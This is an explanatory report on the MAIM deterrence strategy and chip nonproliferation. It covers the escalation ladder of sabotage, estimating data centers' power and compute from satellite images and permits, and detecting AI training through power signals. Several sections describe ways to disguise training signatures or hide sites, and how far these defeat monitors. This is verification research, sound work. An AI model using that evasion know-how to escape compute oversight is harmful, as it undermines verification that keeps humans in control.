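# Data-center visibility and chip nonproliferation in AI deterrence strategies

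## What the deterrence and nonproliferation strategy proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence between states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. Under MAIM, each state would watch its rivals' AI projects and stand ready to sabotage any that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Knowing this, no state would try to build superintelligence alone. The paper also proposes nonproliferation, in which governments would track the specialized processors that AI runs on so that terrorists and small pariah states could not acquire them.

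Both proposals depend on the most capable AI needing an enormous number of these processors, and on developers putting most of them in a few very large buildings.

### Why advanced AI needs large data centers

An AI model consists of billions or trillions of learned numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the model text or other data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), this approach, called deep learning, has turned increasing amounts of data and computing power into steadily better performance for at least a decade. "Compute" is the usual word for this computing power, whether counted in operations or chips.

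No single chip could finish a large training run in a useful time, so developers split the work over tens of thousands of AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and slow links between them leave expensive hardware idle, so developers prefer to keep the chips on one site. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

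Inference means running the finished model. Each copy needs comparatively few chips and exchanges little data with other copies, so a company can spread inference over many sites more easily than training. Inference still takes a great deal of compute in total, because the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts problems repeatedly and the software rewards the good attempts, so much of the training compute is used to run the model.

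Deterrence depends on large data centers being conspicuous and hard to move. Nonproliferation depends on AI chips being scarce and hard to make.

### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

If one state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals will face a country with, in effect, an unlimited supply of superhuman scientists and engineers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defenses, advanced drones and destructive cyberweapons that such a country might develop. They put more emphasis on the pace of invention than on any one weapon, because rivals who learned to counter one would then face another. The worst case is a breakthrough that nullifies a rival's nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding its submarines. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes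 would not reassure Russia.

Nobody knows how likely such dominance is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the power to get one's way in everything and to keep that position indefinitely, and treats its technical possibility as deeply uncertain. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an adversary with superintelligence. These doubts weaken the argument less than one might expect, because it depends on governments fearing such dominance, and a defense ministry that gives it a one-in-ten chance has enough reason to act.

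The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes a dilemma in which a state's AI project threatens its rivals if the state keeps control of it, and threatens every state, including the builder, if the state loses control. Rivals have a motive to stop the project in either case.

Both dangers become most acute in what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Currently, AI helps human researchers. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks describes a hypothetical company with perhaps 200 researchers that trains an AI to do their job and runs 100,000 copies of it around the clock at 100 times human speed. Progress could then become explosive, and people would be supervising very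 little of it.

The argument relies heavily on the recursion. Critics had objected that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, too close for either to pull decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If automated research instead speeds up progress only modestly, a rival has time to catch up and much less reason to resort to sabotage. Rendall and colleagues think early stages of the feedback are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering, but they add that future capabilities remain highly uncertain.

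Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the means, as well as the motive, to disable a rival's project. They point to data centers too large and too hot to hide easily underground, lax security at most AI companies, and a fragile supply chain for advanced chips. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would be slow and would weaken its competitive position.

The authors conclude that states have the motive and means to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, that they will do so or credibly threaten to, and that a state expecting this will hesitate to make a bid. Hendrycks told his interviewer that such a state would still compete in robotics, drones or chipmaking. Superintelligence might come later on terms that other states could accept, with the benefits shared or the project run multilaterally.

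This last inference is the most open to challenge, because states might sabotage each other's projects for years without deterring anyone. Most of the published criticism targets it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* cites unclear red lines (the thresholds meant to trigger a response), limited visibility and the difficulty of attribution. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns of states threatening each other with war over ambiguous conditions.

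### The escalation ladder

Sabotage can range from corrupting a file to bombing a building. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible hostile actions on a five-rung escalation ladder, ordered from the mildest to the most severe.

Espionage is the lowest step. States spy on each other's AI projects to learn how far along they are, so they can judge whether to do anything more. Hendrycks thinks Chinese intelligence can see nearly everything American companies do, so he thinks the United States has more to learn about spying.

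The second rung is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a project so that the resulting model performs worse than expected. The developer may not know whether to blame an enemy or a mistake. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. The third rung is an overt cyberattack that disrupts the data center or its power and cooling. The fourth is a physical attack on the data center. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

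The authors expect states to stay low on the escalation ladder. They say explicitly that they are not advocating attacks on data centers, and Hendrycks in his interview called physical strikes "pretty needless", since a cyberattack on the surrounding power supply would be enough. But such an attack could also harm a city that draws on the same power plant. He therefore borrows the idea of city avoidance from nuclear strategy, under which each side targets the other's military bases and spares its cities. For AI, this means building the largest data centers far from cities, so that an attack on a data center need not hurt a city.

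States can also use the ladder to communicate. A state that responds to a worrying project with a small disruption shows its displeasure and its readiness to go further. Hendrycks and Khoja say that when talks have failed to settle what is unacceptable, an early disruption can show the rival that it has crossed a line. This assumes that the rival notices. Covert sabotage that works as intended is easy to miss, so the rungs that are safest in other respects are also the weakest signals.

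### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The acronym alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can retaliate devastatingly even after the other has struck first. Missiles on submarines, for example, would survive an attack on the homeland and could be used in a second strike, so the attacker would be destroyed too and has no reason to attack. MAD therefore does not require preventing a rival from owning nuclear weapons, only ensuring that using them would be suicidal.

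Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which discourages it by threatening to harm whoever takes it. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) relies entirely on punishment, since it offers no protection against a first strike.

Suppose a state values having superintelligence at *B*, the project costs *C*, its chance of finishing despite sabotage is *p*, and rivals would impose a further penalty *D* on the state for trying. The attempt is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than *C + D*. Denial discourages the attempt by lowering *p*, while punishment does so by raising *D*. If the prize is as large as lasting dominance, denial alone is enough only if it makes *p* very small.

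Most of the ladder in Hendrycks and colleagues' chapter on deterrence is denial, though the chapter does not use the words "denial" and "punishment." A state whose training run is ruined loses what it spent on the run and little else. Punishment plays a large part only near the top, where the ladder includes hostilities against other assets. Hendrycks and Khoja also stress a milder cost. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, even if nobody ever attacked them, and that money would not go into research.

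The other major difference is timing, since a state responds to an attack under MAD but acts under MAIM before its rival has finished building anything. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Strategists who use the terms strictly would call it "preventive", because the aim is to stop a rival from becoming stronger later and no attack is yet under way. The original paper does use the phrase "preventive sabotage".

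If one accepts the comparison, MAIM does not need a force that can survive a first strike. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it does not need attribution either, because a developer that expects its training runs to fail has reason to hesitate even if it cannot tell who is responsible. This reasoning applies to denial but not to the ladder's signalling role, which requires the rival to know who is objecting.

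The word "mutual" also describes MAIM less well than it describes nuclear deterrence. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece that accompanied the paper, describes Vladimir Putin as a leader who might threaten sabotage even though he has little chance of building superintelligence first. Russia would then be a party to MAIM with hardly any AI project of its own to lose.

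The defenders' ambitions are also more modest than the analogy with MAD suggests. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Hendrycks said in the interview that he used the acronym largely as an allusion to MAD. The opinion piece, however, blurred the distinction by using the language of MAD when it warned that destabilizing projects would "provoke retaliation".

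### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the AI superpowers are already in a state of MAIM, since their projects are vulnerable and their rivals would intervene. It also argues that states should maintain this situation and make it more stable.

Hendrycks and his coauthors have described MAIM sometimes as a present condition and sometimes as a future one. The paper uses the present tense, but their opinion piece, released the same week, says that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic. Two weeks later, Hendrycks told an interviewer that he was describing where the world might be once more decision-makers took AI seriously, and that he was not claiming China thought in these terms. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. That seems the most defensible version, because data centers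 may already be vulnerable, but the claim that states will have the resolve to exploit that vulnerability is a prediction.

The strategy calls for states to improve their espionage and cyberattack capabilities so that the threat is credible. They should also spell out the escalation ladder, discuss red lines, build data centers away from cities, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. Eventually, they should let each other verify what goes on inside. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm tells policymakers that they "must put this strategy into action".

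One can accept the description without the recommendation, or the recommendation without the description. Someone who doubts that states would currently sabotage anything might still want them to acquire the means, and someone who expects sabotage might think that building a doctrine around it makes war likelier. Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. This is a fair defense of the description but a weaker defense of the recommendation, which has to be better than other ways states could address the same dangers, such as negotiating limits without standing threats of sabotage.

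### Why chip tracking sits beside deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues propose restraining great powers by influencing their intent, and rogue actors by limiting their capabilities. In this literature, rogue actors are terrorist groups and small pariah states. Deterrence requires an adversary that has something to lose and can be talked to, and a great power usually qualifies. It also already owns AI chips or can obtain them, so rivals cannot hope to take away its ability to build advanced AI and must instead influence its willingness to do so. Rogue actors may not care about threats, and a terrorist group may have no data center worth sabotaging. But they cannot make advanced chips themselves, so others can limit their capabilities by keeping chips from them.

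The feared harms also differ. A rogue actor could use AI with expert knowledge of virology to help produce a biological weapon. Hendrycks thinks this ability matters much less between superpowers and does not expect it to provoke sabotage. Instead, the United States and China share an interest in keeping such tools from spreading, just as they do in keeping nuclear material from terrorists.

The strategy models its chip controls on those for uranium. The authors' opinion piece calls for tight records of where chips go, built-in limits on what high-end chips are authorized to do, and powers for federal agencies to shut down illicit distribution. Later proposals range from export licences and inspections to remote checks of a chip's location. Chips are only one part of the program, because someone who steals a trained model's weights can skip training and needs only enough hardware to run the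 model. The Center for AI Safety's summary therefore lists protections for chips, protections for weights, and safeguards within models against malicious use.

Chip tracking and deterrence can also support each other. Hendrycks and Khoja include location verification, which uses technical means to confirm roughly where a chip is, among the measures great powers might eventually use to reassure one another. A chip register created to counter smuggling could also help a state estimate how much compute a rival has gathered.

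The strategy also covers competitiveness. It proposes that a state adopt AI in its economy and armed forces, and make more of its own chips so that it depends less on Taiwan.

### A forerunner, and the position of governments

Proposals to combine chip tracking with threats against data centers predate MAIM. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made one in a March 2023 TIME article, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes at length. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a cap on training compute that would fall over time, and tracking of every GPU sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

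Yudkowsky's proposal uses some of the same means as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but for a very different purpose. He wanted force to back an international ban that applied to everyone, including militaries, and he rejected any talk of competing national interests. MAIM is built around that competition, needs no treaty in its simpler forms, and lets states keep developing AI as long as none of them rushes to gain dominance.

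No government has publicly adopted MAIM as its doctrine. American policy in 2026 leans towards speed. The Department of War's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January, holds that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked developing a national AI deterrence strategy as the field's top priority. That strategy would deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, while MAIM relies on American AI remaining open to sabotage.

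Talk of strikes has nevertheless moved closer to official circles. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a former Pentagon official called the idea of bombing data centers irresponsible and said that it was taking hold in capitals around the world. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's report on how human-level AI might affect competition between the United States and China. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a call to consider attacking Chinese data centers. Stokes has left government, and his report does not commit anyone in government to a policy.

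Secret plans are harder to rule out. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks on it, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. Governments may therefore already be taking the lowest steps on the escalation ladder, even if none has adopted the theory behind it.

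## Finding and measuring large data centers from outside

Before a state can threaten a rival's data center, it has to know where the site is and roughly how much computing it can do. Private researchers now work out both from public evidence. The research group Epoch AI publishes an inventory of 99 large AI data centers, with estimates of their power and computing capacity. Intelligence agencies also have spies and intercepted communications, so a major power can learn at least as much as these researchers.

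### How analysts find a site

The search for a data center usually starts with text. Epoch AI's analysts, according to its *Methodology*, collect leads from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and then look for the buildings. For instance, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking into a Meta site in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

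Three kinds of equipment together distinguish a data center from a warehouse, which otherwise looks much the same from above. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, stand on the roof or around the walls. Diesel backup generators sit in rows beside the building. A nearby substation takes in power from the grid. Substations in the United States are usually open slabs with visible metalwork, while those in China often have a roof that leaves only the cables showing.

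Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, with pixels ten meters across, can show land clearing and new buildings. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters. Analysts can also check a developer's announcements against a series of images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

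A finished building may still be empty, so analysts look for signs of operation. For Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists colored blurs over spinning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked in front. Thermal images show operation more directly. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a Texas site in which the working chillers and transformers are visible by their heat. Heat shows that machines are running but not what they are calculating, so it could not identify this site as a bitcoin mine.

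Documents provide much of the remaining information. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but it has become less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup capacity than they would need to run at full load.

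Utilities disclose supply arrangements too. In 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI (now SpaceXAI) was receiving 150 megawatts (MW) for its first Colossus data center and had asked for another 150. The Federation of American Scientists' report shows that an analyst could have guessed the second figure by comparing the sizes of two substations in a satellite image. Images can also reveal equipment that permits don't cover. xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at the site, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35.

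Analysts can use chip sales to estimate how many chips there are, but not to locate them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a tally that Epoch AI built from financial reports and analyst estimates, since exact sales numbers are often secret. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Such totals help analysts guess which chips a company put in a particular building. Customs records could in principle show which country a shipment entered, but smugglers have a strong incentive to mislabel their cargo or keep it out of the records.

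### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site's cooling equipment has to match the power of its computers. Epoch AI's analysts took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

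IT power is the power available to servers and networking equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the whole facility's peak power, the analysts multiply IT power by 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives 210.5 MW of cooling, and the water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

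Most estimates are rougher. Based on product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI states a smaller error for IT power, which should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. But the analysts tuned the model partly on the reference cases they used to check it, so the error could be larger at an unfamiliar kind of site.

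Misidentifying equipment causes much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips. For the first Colossus site, the cooling-based estimate was 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

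Several independent clues narrow the range. Epoch AI made six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. For Colossus 2, the successor to the first Colossus, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 121 chillers in a September 2025 image, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX gave a figure of about 210 MW for the first cluster there in the filing for its share offering.

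### The largest known sites

Epoch AI states computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The table lists the five largest American sites by power in its data as of late November 2026, and three Chinese sites. The Chinese estimates come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and Horinger entries, all last updated between July and November.

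| Site | Owner of the chips or site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, US | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, US | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, US | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, US | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, US | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Ulanqab, China | possibly ByteDance | 221 | 123,000 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |
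| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 169 | 32,000 |

A data center's power is a poor guide to its computing capacity. Colossus 2 has about twelve times the computing capacity of the Ulanqab campus, but less than six times the power. Chinese companies use weaker chips, either because they buy domestic ones or because American export rules have limited what Nvidia could sell them. Compute for a given amount of power also varies within China. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same IT power, yet Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's Huawei chips provide two and a half times as much compute as Zhangbei's Nvidia H20s.

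On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's inventory covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, so the true share could be about a third or well over half. The rest is not necessarily secret, since much of it may be at sites under 100 MW, which attract less attention and which Epoch AI has had less reason to look for.

The figures also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months.

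### From megawatts to training compute

A rival that wants to know what a site could train must first estimate how much of the site's power reaches the computers. If a data center draws 1 GW in total and has an overhead factor of 1.2, about 830 MW is left for the computers.

The H100's 700 watts cover only the chip, but its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives the whole server's rating as about 1.28 kilowatts (kW) per chip. According to Epoch AI's figures, networking and other equipment add roughly 14%, which brings the total to a little over 1.4 kW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW per chip.

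A supply of 830 MW can run about 600,000 chips at 1.4 kW each. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 16-bit operations (FLOP) per second, so a training run that uses 40% of this gets 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second from each chip. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the 600,000 chips would perform roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

The GB300, a newer Nvidia chip that SpaceXAI uses in Colossus 2, gives a higher total. SpaceX's filing lists 110,000 of them at 220 MW, or 2 kW each, and networking raises that to about 2.3 kW. Epoch AI's estimate for that cluster implies that each GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s.

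| Step | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 830 MW | 830 MW |
| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2.3 kW |
| Number of chips | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Useful operations per second, per chip | 4 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Total over 90 days | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

An outsider would be unsure of almost every row. In the GB300 case, if the estimate of IT power is off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the total lies between 2 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^27. If the developer's software could also use anywhere from 30% to 50% of the chips' peak speed, the range grows to between 1.5 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27. Epoch AI believes most leading developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips do twice as fast, so the upper end doubles to 10^28. An analyst who cannot tell whether the building holds H100s or GB300s has to lower the bottom end to about 10^27.

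The highest figure is then ten times the lowest. The errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction, so the true value probably lies well inside the range. The type of chip can matter more than everything else. A site with the same power but filled with H20s, at Zhangbei's ratio of compute to power, would reach only about 5 × 10^26. The calculation also assumes that the owner uses the entire site for one training run for three months.

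Measurements from outside are accurate enough to rank a rival's sites and to identify which could support a leading project, but too rough for enforcing a precise limit on training compute unless inspectors or reliable documents show which chips are inside.

### Could a large site stay hidden?

The owners of the sites discussed so far did little to hide them. Writers on verification often assume that satellites would also expose a large secret data center. Parshall, for example, writes that facilities above about 10 MW are "readily detectable via satellite", citing Koopmanschap and Barten. Their figure comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed every one below that size.

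That is weak support for a claim about catching a determined state. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves stress that the figure rests on a single analysis. Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. In a country with 500,000 industrial buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 5,000 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one. The Federation of American Scientists concludes in its report that ordinary satellite photographs, at least those available to the public, are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch.

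A threshold near 10 MW has a physical basis. A facility with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

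Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in a state that actively conceals its sites, though they expect facilities at the upper end of that range to be difficult to hide. They use chip sales to set an outer limit. Subtracting the chips that researchers have traced or probably could trace leaves around a million unaccounted for. This limit is very loose, because a site with a million H100s would be not much smaller than Colossus 2.

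A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. On the assumptions used above, it could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Whether that matters depends on the rival's goal. A state seeking superintelligence could not get there first from a site small enough to hide if doing so requires the largest data centers anyone can build, but it might if better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold.

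*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but would accept the cost and delay only if concealment were its main aim. Heat sensors would probably miss a running site, except in very shallow or calm water. Construction would be much easier to spot, and maintenance visits might also reveal the site later.

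A large secret site also needs power. Satellite images can show transmission lines and substations, and a government can learn much more from its own country's electricity meters. Parshall considers a covert operator in the United States who wants to complete 10^27 FLOP within two years at one site. This would take about 20,000 H100s running continuously and drawing 32 MW. To avoid attention, the operator would have to draw that power from behind the meter of a host that already uses at least five times as much. Only around fifty American industrial sites use that much power, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and regulators already collect detailed records on all of them.

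Smaller clusters can be hidden in far more places, but a large training run needs many clusters. If an operator spreads *k* clusters over *N* possible hosts and inspectors visit *m* hosts at random, the chance that they find none of the clusters is about (1 − *m/N*)^*k*. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 131 clusters of 16 chips, with some 235,000 possible hosts. About 5,300 visits over two years would reduce the chance of finding none to 5%. The American workplace-safety agency makes some 30,000 inspections a year. The estimate assumes that inspectors detect a cluster whenever they visit its host.

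Utilities have done something similar. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, wanted to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, so it compared the power entering parts of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that each grower drew 20 to 40 kW, about as much as a 16-chip cluster, and reports that the utility cut annual theft by more than 80%.

All of this applies to a government searching its own territory, or to inspectors under a treaty. A hostile intelligence service cannot inspect sites in person or count on honest meter readings, and the state that runs the grid may itself be the covert operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that naval reactors already produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could perhaps power a secret site without the grid.

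Such a project may be easier to discover through its people and suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with supplier records, social media posts and news reports, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. Hundreds of builders and technicians would also know about a large site, and any of them could reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information is not enough to estimate well what intelligence agencies could find by combining all these methods. It is therefore fair to call a large data center "easily detected" if a company builds it in the usual way, but this is only a guess for one that a state designs to be hidden.

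### What the United States and China can see of each other

American data centers are better documented. Local governments post permits online, utilities announce how much power they will supply, and companies tell investors how many chips they have. SpaceX's filing gives the number and type of processors at Colossus 2, which satellite images could not show. Developers try to hide their plans at first, but the secrecy rarely lasts past construction. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that they often work through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

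Chinese sites are less open, but outsiders can still observe them. VNET, the company behind the Ulanqab campus, announced its agreement with the city government in March 2024, the same month that satellite images show land clearing began. A local government notice in September 2026 showed that another building at Horinger had passed an important step towards opening. Outsiders know less about plans, chips and users. Where permits are missing, Epoch AI cannot see as far ahead, and its listing of ByteDance as the Ulanqab campus's user is speculative.

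Satellite imagery is one area where the United States may have the advantage. The high-resolution images that Epoch AI buys come from Western companies such as Vantor and Airbus, and Chinese analysts seem to use Western images too. In early 2026 a Chinese company, MizarVision, published satellite images of American forces during tensions with Iran, and some Chinese commentators took them as evidence of China's growing abilities. But Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, told Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, that he was "100% sure" the images came from American and European satellites.

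This is weak evidence about the Chinese government's own reconnaissance satellites. A data center is also a much easier target than a warship because it stays in one place for years, so an old image is nearly as useful as a new one. Washington could press American vendors to stop selling pictures of AI sites, but China could still use its own satellites and the sites' permits.

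## Judging what a data center is being used for

An analyst who has located a data center and estimated its size still does not know what the chips inside are doing. They could be running a chatbot, training a new model, or running AI systems that do research on their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten only the projects that could upset the balance of power and to spare ordinary commercial services, so their strategy needs a way to tell these uses apart.

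### Power and network signals

During training, a data center's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate together at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. Inference lacks this cycle; a chatbot service's power use, for example, fluctuates irregularly because requests arrive at random. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, during which the data center's power use changed by tens of megawatts when many chips started or stopped work together.

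In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated a data center with one dominant training run among several smaller jobs, then replaced the dominant run with inference. Their program tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With five minutes of readings and a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of the training runs. The meter must take at least two readings a second, a modest rate.

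The most effective of the eight tested ways to disguise the rhythm hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect 87% of the runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard.

These figures come from simulations because companies keep facility-scale measurements private, and Kimpson and colleagues had no real traces to check their model of inference against. Their program also detects a regular cycle regardless of its cause, and some kinds of bulk inference have a similar one. Energy storage installed to protect the grid could flatten the signal before it reaches the meter. A rival state has a more basic problem because it has no meter there. Satellite images do not record power use several times a second, so someone would have to place a sensor on the supply,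 with or without the owner's permission.

Measurements on real hardware exist for single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's weights, which inference lacks. They also tested four ways to disguise training. One cut detection to between 48% and 88% until they added a rule that looks for the weight update. All four slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

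A classifier of this sort may miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by recording only the work that the operator had declared and flagging anything that looked different. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 100,000 chips each had a separate monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need some way to pool the readings. The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

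Network layout is another clue, since training needs fast links throughout a site and inference does not. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that software could classify work from measurements at network switches as well as at chips. But the layout shows only what a site can do, and a data center built for training can also serve chatbot users. Better methods of training across distant sites may also make fast links less necessary. The cables are indoors, so only an inspector, an informant or a hacker could examine them.

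### Why automated research is harder to recognize

All of these tests separate training from inference, but the greatest fear behind MAIM is an intelligence recursion, which would use most of its chips for inference. Copies of a finished model would write code, plan experiments and read the results. A meter could therefore give much the same reading for 100,000 automated researchers as for a chatbot service. Chatbot use should fall at night, but a company can fill the quiet hours with other work. Training is also a poor sign of danger, because leading companies routinely train large models.

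The remaining evidence concerns people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges that AI research is harder to detect than past programs to build weapons of mass destruction, because its only conspicuous inputs are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests that intelligence agencies start with the individuals and organizations most likely to do forbidden work, then use informants and intercepted communications. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which would monitor where researchers are employed.

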